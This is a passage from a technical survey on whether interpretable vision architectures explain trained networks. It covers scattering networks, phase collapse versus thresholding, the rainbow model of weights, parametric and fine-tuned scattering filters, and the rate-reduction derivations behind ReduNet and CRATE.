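Ordinary networks with real filters and rectifiers can do the same thing, because adding up the rectified responses of a filter at all phases gives the modulus, apart from a constant factor. Four phases already give a fair approximation. For a response a + bi, they give |a| + |b|, which is at most √2 times the modulus. For example, 3 + 4i gives 7, while the modulus is 5. The first layer of AlexNet contains pairs of filters that look like two phases of one wavelet. A network in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*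 (2024) has a similar design, with five fixed filters and their negatives, each followed by a rectifier. Together, these are equivalent to an absolute value plus a skip connection.

### Removing phases or removing weak responses

According to a competing explanation, deep networks work by thresholding, which sets weak responses to zero and shrinks the rest without changing their phase. The modulus removes the phase and keeps only the strength. For example, a threshold of 1 reduces a response of strength 3 and phase 30° to strength 2 and leaves its phase at 30°, while the modulus turns the same response into the number 3.

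Thresholding does not help with the striped images. A threshold of 1.5 reduces the first class's responses to zero and the second's to 0.5, 0.5i, −0.5 and −0.5i, so both classes still average zero.

Guth and colleagues tested this by replacing the modulus in their network with operations that change only the strength. One was thresholding with trained thresholds, and the others compressed large responses in various ways. The errors on CIFAR-10 were:

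| Non-linearity | Without skip connection | With skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.7% | 19.2% |
| Sigmoid | 38.5% | 17.0% |
| Soft sign | 39.9% | 19.5% |

Without a skip connection, all four alternatives did worse than the fixed scattering transform's 27.7%, even though they had trained mixing matrices.

This changed the account that the same three researchers, Zarka, Guth and Mallat, had given a year earlier. Their 2020 paper treated two mechanisms as equally important. Rectified wavelets separate the class averages, and thresholding then concentrates each class around its average. Their results seemed to show that both were necessary. Learning the channel mixing alone reduced the ImageNet error to 42.3%, and adding thresholding reduced it to 31.4%, or to 29.7% with a variant that can also remove signs.

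The 2021 network reached 30.1% without thresholding. It also applies wavelets eleven times, compared with six in the earlier network, and adds the skip connection. Even so, its result shows that thresholding is not necessary for this level of accuracy.

In the 2020 paper, thresholding and the absolute value did about equally well on MNIST with a single trained layer, with errors of 1.4% and 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, the absolute value did better, with an error of 28.1% compared with 34.8% for thresholding. This may be because MNIST digits are centred, so the average 3 looks different from the average 7, while objects in CIFAR-10 photographs can be anywhere, so their class averages are nearly uniform images.

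Guth and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why repeated thresholding stops helping. A sparse description of an image concentrates the unpredictability in the phases. They prove that when the phases are completely random, no further change of coordinates can make the description much sparser. By their numerical estimate, the sum of the strengths can fall by at most about 11%. A second round of thresholding therefore has little to remove, unless an intermediate step makes the phases less random. They think this also explains why earlier networks built on sparse codes worked, since those codes were non-negative and computing them removed signs as well as weak responses.

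### Does equal accuracy reveal the mechanism?

Guth and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of deep networks "mostly relies on phase collapses", and that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient for linearly separating classes in complex image collections. A network whose only non-linearity is a modulus after wavelet filters matches the accuracy of ResNet-18, so the claim of sufficiency is well supported for networks of this size.

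It does not follow that ResNet-18 works this way. Several quite different designs reached the same level on ImageNet:

| Design | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scattering, then a 10-layer residual network | 68.7% |
| Learned scattering with soft thresholding | 68.6% |
| Learned scattering with a thresholded rectifier | 70.3% |
| Learned scattering with phase collapse and skip connection | 69.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% or 69.8%, depending on the training run |

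Matching ResNet-18's accuracy does not show that a model shares its mechanism, because models that work in different ways have matched it. Inferring the mechanism from accuracy would have supported thresholding in 2020 and phase collapse in 2021, although ResNet-18 had not changed.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different decisions. If their errors are 30.1% and 30.2%, they could fail on almost the same photographs or on entirely different ones. In the second case, one would be right and the other wrong on 60.3% of the collection.

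For a similar reason, the success of wavelet filters is weak evidence about trained filters. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports experiments on residual networks that separate filtering across positions from mixing across channels. Networks with random, frozen spatial filters came close to fully trained ones if they learned the channel mixing, while networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. Not every fixed filter works, but random ones work well enough that matching a trained network with wavelets does not show that the trained network contains wavelets.

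The experiments with other non-linearities are better evidence, because they test what happens when a mechanism is missing. Guth and colleagues repeated them on ResNet-18, without wavelets or offsets, retraining the network for each non-linearity. The ImageNet top-1 errors were 32.6% with the usual rectifier, 35.3% with the absolute value, and between 44.6% and 50.0% with three operations that preserve signs. Removing or altering signs therefore seems important in ordinary residual networks too.

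But the absolute value, the real-valued version of phase collapse, is 5.1 points worse than the standard ResNet-18 at 30.2%. Guth and colleagues call the two comparable, yet this gap is fifty times the one they base their claim of equal accuracy on. The rectifier and the offsets evidently contribute something that removing signs does not. Retraining also lets the network find a new solution, so the experiment shows what this architecture needs to learn well, not what the original trained network computes. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the original network's filters, as with the paired filters in AlexNet, or change its phases and strengths directly and see how its decisions change.

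### Newer networks

ResNet-18 was already a modest target when these papers appeared. Oyallon and colleagues list a 200-layer residual network at 78.3%, almost ten points above their hybrid. Newer compact networks do better still. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a convolutional network from 2023, reached 82.7% on ImageNet when all its spatial filters came from a set of eight frozen ones.

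Researchers derived those eight filters from trained networks by sorting millions of trained filters into groups and searching for the smallest set that could replace them. The eight are six simple difference filters, a smooth blob and a sharpening filter. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced these eight with filters computed from a formula, using small differences of a bell-shaped smoothing function, and the accuracy was still 82.5%. Unlike the argument from equal accuracy, this argument starts from filters that training produced.

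The result also shows that little of the learning is in the spatial filters. For 768 channels, a 7 × 7 filter on each channel has 37,632 weights in total, while one matrix that mixes the channels has 589,824. Fixing the filters lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point and still leaves nearly all the weights to be trained.

More recent work mostly uses scattering as a reference point for other methods. Fichera and colleagues propose it as a baseline for judging models' uncertainty estimates on images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) compares it with CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text. In a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings, CLIP's outputs separate the two groups along the main directions in which the outputs vary. A linear model on scattering coefficients predicted up to 41% of the variation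 along the first direction, and a small trained network up to 60%.

Asperti then tested whether these predictions captured what CLIP responds to. He altered paintings slightly to change the prediction made from their scattering coefficients, and measured how far CLIP's output moved. It moved by at most 0.020 on average, compared with 0.079 when he used CLIP itself to choose the alterations. Better predictors did not move CLIP's output further, as a trained predictor with 1,009 coefficients explained 60% of the variation and moved the output by 0.014, while one with 61 coefficients explained 54% and moved it by 0.020. However, the results varied widely from painting to painting.

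## Do the weights stay readable once part of the network is trained?

A network with fixed spatial filters stores everything it learns in its channel-mixing matrices and its final classifier. Nobody chooses the entries of those matrices by hand, so researchers have tried to describe them statistically and to restrict training so that the weights keep a known form.

### Different weights, same function

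Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images end with different weight matrices even when the networks are equally accurate. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) looked for what such runs have in common. They studied residual networks and the learned scattering networks that remove phases with a modulus.

Earlier researchers had noticed that if two wide networks learn the same task, the dot product between the activations of two images (the numbers a layer outputs for them) is nearly the same in both networks. One network's activations are then approximately a rotation of the other's. Suppose a layer of network A represents two images by (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the same layer of network B represents them by (−4, 3) and (0, 1). B's activations are A's turned by 90 degrees, and the dot product is 3 in both. A neuron in A's next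 layer with weights (1, 2) returns 3 + 8 = 11 for the first image. A neuron in B's next layer also returns 11 if its weights are A's turned by the same 90 degrees, which gives (−2, 1). Someone comparing the two neurons weight by weight would wrongly conclude that they do different things.

### Weights as random draws

The rainbow model treats each row of a mixing matrix, which holds the weights of one neuron, as an independent draw from a probability distribution. Each layer has its own distribution, and all training runs share it. The runs differ in their draws, and each layer's draws are rotated to match the activations of the layer before. In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so its covariance matrix C describes it completely:

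W = G Ĉ^(1/2), with Ĉ = Aᵀ C A.

G is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, and A is the rotation that aligns the previous layer's activations with those of a reference network. For example, if a covariance has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), every draw has the form (g, −g), so all neurons measure the difference between the same two channels and vary only in strength and sign.

Guth and colleagues prove that wide networks drawn from the same distributions compute almost the same function. For one layer with d neurons, the average squared error after alignment is at most

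c · d^(−η), with η = (α − 1) / (2(2α − 1)).

Here α describes how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal direction to the next, and must be above 1. With α = 2, η is 1/6, so the layer must become 64 times wider to halve the bound. In a deep network every layer contributes a similar term, and the error of the final output goes to zero as all layers get wider.

The theorem is about networks drawn from the model. Whether training produces such networks is an open problem, so the evidence for the model is experimental.

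### How well the model fits trained networks

The main experiments used scattering networks with seven hidden layers, which reach 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Guth and colleagues varied the width by a factor of 64. As the width increased, the aligned activations of every layer came closer to those of a large reference network. The measured α was close to 1, where the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so the networks converged much better than the theorem guarantees. Most layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet behaved the same way, but in the last few layers the error was still about as large as the activations themselves at the greatest width tested.

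The covariances were simple. In a smaller network with 128 channels, about 30 directions carried the useful information, and removing the others from the weights did not reduce accuracy. The removed directions looked like noise left over from the random initialization. In networks trained on ImageNet, the learned part had roughly 10 directions in the early layers and roughly 60 in the late ones.

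The most demanding test was to throw the trained weights away. Guth and colleagues estimated the covariances from one trained network, drew new random weights for all seven layers and aligned each layer with the one before it:

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| New weights, original classifier after alignment | 85% |
| New weights, retrained classifier | 89% |

The network therefore keeps most of its accuracy even when every individual weight in the hidden layers is lost. It is less clear how much of that accuracy depends on the learned covariances. Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but Guth and colleagues also cite an untrained one that reaches 90%.

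Training mostly stretched the whole population of neurons along a few directions, while the neurons kept their positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch almost recovers the random weights from which training began, so an individual weight in such a network depends largely on those random starting values.

The Gaussian version fails in narrow networks, and on ImageNet it is inadequate at the widths people use. Other researchers have found individual neurons in ImageNet networks that respond to recognisable things, which would be surprising if neurons were interchangeable random draws. The model also depends on the fixed wavelets, because trained spatial filters are selective for frequency and orientation, which a single Gaussian distribution cannot produce. Even on CIFAR-10, the fit gets worse with depth. Once the covariance has been divided out, the weights should look like noise,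 but 2% of their eigenvalues in layer 2 and 8% in layer 6 fell outside the range for noise.

### What a covariance leaves unnamed

The covariance of a layer's weights shows which combinations of inputs the layer uses, how strongly it uses them, and how many it does not need. It also gives a reason not to explain such a network one neuron at a time, since another training run would have produced different neurons but the same overall function.

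But we can know which directions matter without knowing what they measure. In the first layer, one could describe a direction as, say, the difference between vertical and horizontal ripples, because the inputs come straight from the image. By the fourth layer this is harder, because each input is the output of a randomly drawn neuron, and each of the 30 directions that matter is a weighted sum of hundreds of these outputs.

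Many of these directions may also have little to do with the classes. Guth and colleagues found that the directions in which a layer's input varies most, which require no labels to compute, are close to the learned ones, especially in early layers. The early covariances therefore mainly reflect what photographs look like and give little information about how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

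### Learning four numbers per wavelet

Training can also be confined to numbers that have names from the start. *Parametric Scattering Networks* keeps every filter a Morlet wavelet but lets training choose its width, frequency, orientation and aspect ratio (how elongated it is). A bank with two scales and eight orientations has 16 wavelets and hence 64 trainable numbers. A variant trains one set of four numbers per scale and spaces the orientations evenly, which leaves eight. The paper compares both with fixed wavelets, and with a version that starts from the same wavelets but lets training change every pixel of every filter. With a linear classifier, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

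| What training changes in the filters | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 48.1% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Four numbers per wavelet | 37.8% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 69.6% |
| Four numbers per scale | 39.7% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 66.7% |
| Every pixel | 32.3% | 47.1% | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Training the four named parameters of each wavelet improved results at every sample size. Training every filter pixel separately gave worse results than leaving the filters fixed, even with 50,000 images. With a trained network on top and all the images, training every pixel beat the fixed filters (93.0% against 92.3%), but training only the four parameters per wavelet did better still (93.6%).

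The trained parameters are easy to read. Training made the wavelets more selective for orientation on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and less selective on photographs of materials. *Parametric Scattering Networks* suggests that edges matter for recognising objects but not textures. This is plausible, but the accuracies do not support it for textures. The texture filters moved furthest from the standard bank, yet the linear classifier scored 66.1% with them and 66.2% with the fixed ones. Parameters can evidently change a lot without mattering to the task, so a change that is easy to read does not necessarily reveal anything about the data.

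Some of the proofs also no longer apply after training. The trained wavelets don't cover the frequencies evenly, so energy conservation is not guaranteed. Because the filters still have a formula, one could compute their combined strength at each frequency to check which guarantees still hold. The paper instead measured stability, and found that when a chest X-ray was slightly rotated, sheared or rescaled, the trained features changed about as much as the fixed ones. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) still uses the method, learning Morlet parameters for radar images.

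In *Learning-Based Scattering Transform for Explainable Classification*, Mahiout, Fillatre and Deruaz-Pepin instead learned the short filters freely to classify recordings of ship noise, while keeping the sequence of filtering, modulus and averaging. They call the result intrinsically explainable. The sequence of steps is explainable, but the training does not require the filters to remain wavelets. The network reached 81.25% on real recordings, compared with 94.3% for a residual network that used hand-designed features in a slightly different setting.

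### Starting from exact scattering weights

Zhang and colleagues let training change all the filter values but try to keep them near a starting point with a known meaning. Each block of their network applies an averaging filter and four Morlet wavelets, all 5 pixels wide, and then keeps every second position. Repeating the block has the same effect as using larger wavelets. The filters that connect different channels start at zero. Before training, the output is therefore exactly a scattering transform, and each coefficient estimates a known statistic of the texture in the image.

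Training first adjusts only the linear classifier. It then adjusts all the weights, with a penalty of strength λ that grows with their distance from the starting values. With λ = 0, only the small learning rate keeps the weights near those values.

The mathematical argument for staying close is a bound on the error on new images. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network whose weights lie within distance R of the start,

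true error ≤ margin error + 4 √[ (R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1) ].

M is the number of training images, d is the number of weight matrices, and h is their largest dimension. The margin error is the share of training images for which the correct class does not outscore every other class by more than a margin γ. τ is how much the weights can change before any class score changes by γ/4.

The proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights, keeping it weak enough that the scores barely change. It then compares two distributions of noisy weights, one centred on the starting weights and the other on the trained weights. The further apart the centres are relative to the noise, the more the network could have fitted chance patterns in the training set. The first distribution must not depend on the data, and scattering weights meet this condition because they come from a formula.

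The main term is proportional to R/√M only while τ is fixed, but τ shrinks as the weights move away. In the scattering case with two wavelets per path, the term grows roughly as R(1 + R), so raising R from 1 to 2 triples it. The bound is also very loose. With R = 1, τ = 0.1, h = 100, d = 10 and 10,000 images, the second term is about 11.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the bound to justify limiting how far the weights move and do not calculate its value.

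The bound does not depend on whether the weights have a meaning. It also holds for a network that starts from random weights, provided someone chose them before seeing the data. Starting from scattering weights is better only if a good classifier lies near them, which experiments must determine.

### Results on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on DTD (47 kinds of texture, with 120 images each), EuroSAT (satellite images sorted by land use), MINC-2500 (photographs of materials in everyday surroundings) and SuroTex (a large collection of close-up textures). They compared it with fixed scattering and with the same architecture started from random weights. The third rival was Zarka, Guth and Mallat's 2020 network, which combines learned channel mixing with thresholding. All four used a linear classifier at the end. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with the smallest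 training set and with all the data:

| Dataset and share of training data | Fixed scattering | Random start | Scattering start, λ = 0 | Scattering start, λ = 1 | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
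| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

With the least data (one image per class on SuroTex and at most nine elsewhere), the scattering start came first on all four datasets, though its lead on MINC-2500 was smaller than the variation between runs. On MINC-2500, the network with learned mixing was ahead with 1% of the data and led by 12 points with all of it. That dataset least resembles pure texture, so statistics of the whole image suit it worst. On SuroTex, the network with learned mixing led narrowly from 5% of the data onwards, but it had 37.2 million weights, compared with 112,000 for the scattering start.

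The penalty did not improve accuracy in any row of the table. On the full MINC-2500 it cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 20.2 points to 3.0, as the theory suggests, but it did so by lowering training accuracy from about 77% to 53%, and test accuracy fell too. The benefit thus came mainly from the starting point. Another experiment supports this. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, reduced the randomly started network's accuracy on the full DTD from 34.1% to 2.5% at λ = 1, close to guessing. Pulling the same network towards the scattering weights avoided this collapse.

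These results are hard to reconcile with those of *Parametric Scattering Networks*, where making every filter pixel trainable hurt performance. The discrepancy may arise because the two studies used different images, or because Zhang and colleagues also let channels mix and trained in two stages. No experiment separates these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues excluded parametric scattering from their comparison for having so few trainable parameters.

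### Are the trained filters still wavelets?

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the values of each filter still add up to zero, as they must in a wavelet. The sum stayed small in the typical fine-tuned filter but was large in the randomly initialized network. In the worst fine-tuned filter, the sum drifted further from zero as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the drift. They call this check weak because it can rule out that a filter is a wavelet but cannot confirm it.

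They then measured how far each trained filter was from the nearest Morlet wavelet. Filters that had moved less were closer to one. Among filters that had moved equally far, those with a scattering start were closer than those with a random start. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter that starts as a Morlet wavelet and moves a distance r is at most r from the nearest one, while a random filter starts far from all of them.

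In the last check, which covered the bank as a whole, the orientations, frequencies and bandwidths of the fitted wavelets hardly changed with λ = 1, but shifted considerably with λ = 0 on every dataset except EuroSAT. The most accurate version is therefore usually the one whose filters have changed most.

### Does staying close preserve the meaning?

The framework assumes that weights near an interpretable starting point keep its interpretation, at least roughly. Continuity gives this some support, since the lemma behind the bound also limits how far a trained feature can be from the original scattering coefficient. For a path with two wavelets, the feature changes by at most 2r(1 + r) times the size of the image if each filter changes by r. If r is small enough, the original description must remain nearly correct.

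In practice r may have to be very small. If r = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 times the size of the image. In Bruna and Mallat's photographs, all second-order coefficients together had only about 0.12 times that size with an 8-pixel window. The guarantee would therefore permit a change larger than the coefficients it is meant to protect. (The lemma also treats each path separately, whereas the trained networks can mix channels.)

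A small change in the weights can matter. The simple classifier from the beginning multiplies the average of |x[n] − x[n−1]| by 5 and subtracts 2. Suppose training moves its filter from (1, −1) to (1, −0.9), a change of 7% relative to the filter's size. A flat signal with the value 10 everywhere now gives |10 − 9| = 1 and a score of 3. The feature now depends partly on brightness, so the classifier reports a change where there is none.

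The zero-sum check would detect this error but miss one between channels. If a filter connecting two channels grows from zero into a perfect Morlet wavelet with a tenth of the usual strength, and the neighbouring channel is ten times as strong, the new filter contributes as much as the original. Every filter is still a wavelet, but the output now combines two paths. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that wavelet-like filters are necessary but not sufficient to keep the whole model interpretable.

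The distance that weights move during training can also exaggerate how much the network has changed. If two neurons swap places and the next layer's weights swap with them, the weights may have moved a long way, but the network still computes the same function. The rainbow experiments show that whole networks can differ by such rearrangements, and by rotations too. In parametric scattering, training is confined to a family of wavelets, so each filter has a frequency and an orientation that anyone can look up, however far it has moved.

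On the full MINC-2500, fine-tuning with λ = 1 raised accuracy from 40.6% to 50.0%, while the fitted wavelets barely changed. The improvement must therefore come from something the fitted parameters leave out, such as the connections between channels, small departures from the Morlet shape or the retrained classifier. The scattering interpretation explains the features that gave 40.6% but doesn't identify what produced the improvement.

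A direct test would be to replace every trained filter with its closest Morlet wavelet, remove the connections between channels and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the readable description would account for what the network does. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test. Guth and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their own description by replacing the trained weights with new draws. Accuracy fell from 92% to 85% or 89%, and the size of the drop measures how much their covariances fail to capture.

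## Does deriving a network from a stated objective make the trained network transparent?

A designer can state an objective for good features and derive the layers by unrolling an algorithm that optimizes it, instead of starting from weights with a known meaning. The derivation explains why the layers have their form, but it describes the trained network only if its approximations are good enough and its assumptions still hold after training.

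### From an iterative algorithm to a layer

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, trace unrolling to Gregor and LeCun, who in 2010 turned a sparse-coding algorithm into a network. Sparse coding minimises ½‖Dα − x‖² + λ‖α‖₁, the objective that Zarka and colleagues used on scattering coefficients, with x as the input, D as the dictionary and α as the non-negative amounts of its patterns. Iterative soft-thresholding repeats one step:

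α ← ReLU(α + ηDᵀ(x − Dα) − ηλ)

Here x − Dα is the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained, and η sets the step size.

Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input is (3, 0), λ is 1 and η is 0.5:

| Step | Amount of first pattern | Amount of second pattern | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.14 | 2.61 |
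| 4 | 1.76 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 | 2.50 |

The second pattern overlaps with the input, so its amount is positive at first. As the first pattern accounts for more of the input, the second is no longer needed and its amount falls to zero.

The same step can be written as

α ← ReLU((I − ηDᵀD)α + ηDᵀx − ηλ),

which is a matrix times the previous code, plus a contribution from the input and an offset, followed by a rectifier. That is a network layer. Stopping after a fixed number of steps gives a network of fixed depth, and training can then adjust the matrices so that a few steps are enough.

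Training can also break the algorithm, because the objective is guaranteed to fall only if η is small enough for the dictionary. Suppose η is 0.5, the dictionary has a single pattern of length 1, and the input has length 3 and points in the same direction. The first step then lowers the objective from 4.5 to 3. If training triples the length of the pattern and η stays the same, the first step raises the objective from 4.5 to 44.5, even though the layer's formula hasn't changed.

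### The coding rate

Sparse coding concerns one input at a time. Rate reduction is an objective for a whole set of features. It uses the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to store n features of d numbers each with precision ε, assuming that they come from a Gaussian distribution:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ)

The columns of Z are the features. The rate is large when they spread over many directions and small when they crowd into a few. The rate reduction subtracts the average rate within the classes from the rate of everything together:

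ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ contains the nⱼ features of class j, and R(Zⱼ) uses nⱼ in place of n. Maximising ΔR keeps each class compact and makes different classes point in different directions.

Suppose each of two classes has one feature of length 1 in two dimensions, and ε = 1. The factor d/nε² is 1 for both features together and 2 for a single class. Each class has rate ½ ln(1 + 2) = 0.549. If the features are orthogonal, ZZᵀ is the identity matrix and the joint rate is ½ ln 4 = 0.693. If they are identical, the joint rate is ½ ln 3, the same as the rate of each class.

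| Angle between the features | Joint rate | Average rate within classes | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.661 | 0.549 | 0.112 |
| 90° | 0.693 | 0.549 | 0.144 |

### ReduNet computes its weights from a formula

*ReduNet* (2021) describes a network in which every layer moves the features a small step along the gradient of ΔR. Differentiating the two terms gives the matrices

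E = a(I + aZZᵀ)⁻¹ and Cⱼ = aⱼ(I + aⱼZⱼZⱼᵀ)⁻¹,

where a = d/nε² and aⱼ = d/nⱼε². A layer then updates each feature z by

z ← z + η(Ez − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) πⱼ Cⱼz)

and rescales it to length 1. The number πⱼ is the degree to which z belongs to class j, which the network has to estimate because new inputs have no labels.

If one feature of the 60° pair lies 30° above the horizontal axis and the other 30° below it, E multiplies horizontal components by 0.4 and vertical ones by 0.667, giving more weight to the direction in which the features have smaller components. With known classes and η = 1, one layer widens the angle from 60° to about 72° and raises the rate reduction from 0.112 to 0.131.

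Ordinary training uses back-propagation, which repeatedly works out how each weight affects the final error and adjusts the weights. ReduNet doesn't need it. A program computes E and the Cⱼ from the training features, applies the layer, and computes the next layer's matrices from the result. Every weight therefore has a stated reason, as does the form of the layer. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), an earlier paper on the construction, left fine-tuning with back-propagation for later work.

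Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) report in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* that direct implementations of ReduNet had not been competitive on large real-world datasets. They gave up ReduNet's computed weights but kept the idea of deriving the layers from an objective.

### CRATE: compress, then sparsify

Their network, CRATE, is a transformer. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as patches of an image or fragments of words, and represents each piece as a list of numbers called a token. An attention head compares the tokens and adds to each one a weighted average of the others, giving the most weight to similar tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, followed by a step that processes each token separately.

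CRATE's objective is to maximise

R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where Z now contains the tokens of one input. The first term spreads the tokens out. The second compresses them within a set of low-dimensional subspaces, one for each head, with Uₖ holding the directions that span subspace k. The last term counts the non-zero entries. Subspaces have replaced classes, so the objective needs no labels.

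The attention step is supposed to reduce the compression term by following its gradient, in three approximations:

1. The exact gradient requires the inverse of I + M for every head, where M contains the similarities between tokens, scaled by a constant β. This is slow, so Yu and colleagues replace (I + M)⁻¹ with I − M. For single numbers, this works well at 0.1 (0.909 becomes 0.9) and badly at 3 (0.25 becomes −2).
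2. A softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, so that each token interacts mainly with tokens from its own subspace.
3. If the subspaces together cover the tokens, a step of size κ simplifies to (1 − βκ)Z + βκ·A(Z), where A(Z) is the combined output of the attention heads.

An ordinary attention head has three trained matrices, two for comparing tokens and one for determining what to pass on, but in the derivation all three are the same matrix, Uₖ.

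The sparsifying step is meant to handle the remaining terms, sparsity and spread. If a dictionary D is orthogonal, describing the tokens in terms of its patterns does not change their coding rate, so only sparsity remains, and one soft-thresholding step reduces it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no rigorous theoretical justification. They also derived a slightly different step more carefully under extra assumptions, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.8% to 68.6%.

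### What the derivation fixes and what training sets

| Part | In the derivation | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three matrices of a head | All equal to Uₖ | All equal to Uₖ |
| Old tokens in the attention step | Multiplied by 1 − βκ | Multiplied by 1 |
| Output matrix of the heads | Made up of the Uₖ | A separate, freely trained matrix |
| Subspaces Uₖ | Given, orthonormal, nearly perpendicular to one another | Trained |
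| Dictionary D | Given, orthogonal | Trained |
| Step size and threshold for sparsifying | Any suitable values | Both settings 0.1, chosen by hand |
| Encoding of patches and positions, final classifier | Not covered | Freely trained |

The training loss also omits the objective. Back-propagation adjusts the subspaces and dictionaries to reduce classification error, without rewarding compression or sparsity. Yu and colleagues describe this as a separation between forward "optimization" and backward "learning".

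Restoring the derived matrix in place of the free output matrix lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.8% to 63.3%. Those 7.5 points therefore depend on a part of the network that the objective does not explain.

### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images:

| Network | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
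|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

CRATE's developers call its performance similar to that of standard transformers with a similar number of parameters, which is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small. But ViT-Tiny beats CRATE-Large with less than a tenth of the parameters. After pre-training on 14 million photographs, CRATE-Base reached 79.5% accuracy, while a ViT-Base with more than twice as many parameters reached 85.8%. On four text collections, a CRATE model with 60 million parameters had an average prediction loss of 4.61, compared with 4.25 for a GPT-2 model with 64 million (lower is better).

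Later versions have done better. CRATE-α changes the sparsifying step and the training recipe, and Yu and colleagues report that it closes much, but not all, of the gap on some vision tasks. The Token Statistics Transformer starts from a different form of the rate-reduction objective, which yields an attention step whose computation grows only linearly with the number of tokens.

### Does the objective fall from layer to layer?

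Yu and colleagues measured the compression term after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each sparsifying step, averaged over 1,000 images. Both measures usually fell from layer to layer in trained CRATE models, but did not fall effectively in untrained ones. The layers of an ordinary ViT did not optimise the objective.

A compression term that falls from layer to layer does not prove that any attention step compressed its own input, because each layer has its own subspaces. The term at layer 5 measures the tokens against different directions from the term at layer 4. Testing whether a step compressed its input requires measuring the same tokens before and after that step, against the same subspaces.

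Hu and colleagues did this in a small experiment with 196 random tokens, 12 attention-only layers and random orthonormal subspaces. Every layer raised the coding rate that it was supposed to lower. The cause is the coefficient of the old tokens. The approximate gradient has one part that shrinks the tokens and another that enlarges them, and the built layer keeps only the second. With one token consisting of one number, z = 1, the rate is ½ ln(1 + z²) and the attention output is z itself. A step of size 0.5, with β = 1, gives:

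| Update | New z | Coding rate (0.347 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient: z − 0.5z/(1 + z²) | 0.75 | 0.223 |
| Derived approximation: 0.5z + 0.5A(z) | 1 | 0.347 |
| Form used in the network: z + 0.5A(z) | 1.5 | 0.589 |

The experiment left out the normalisation that real CRATE models apply before each step. Some of the increase may therefore come from the tokens growing in size, which normalisation would undo.

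Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective, written as a quantity to minimise, across the layers of complete models before and after training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, its value fell over roughly the first nine of twelve layers and then rose. Training increased the value at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information the task needs.

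This does not necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that training made the layers follow the objective better. They measured two terms separately, on other images, and left out the spread of the tokens. Training could also raise the whole curve while making it fall more steeply from layer to layer. Neither result shows that a trained CRATE network optimises its full objective.

#### Faithful versions and accurate versions

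Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the attention step is closer to its stated purpose. They compared four versions on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output matrix as derived | 76.9% |
| Same, but subtracting the attention output so that it compresses | 81.5% |
| Derived output matrix, transposed | 85.5% |
| Freely trained output matrix (standard CRATE) | 86.7% |

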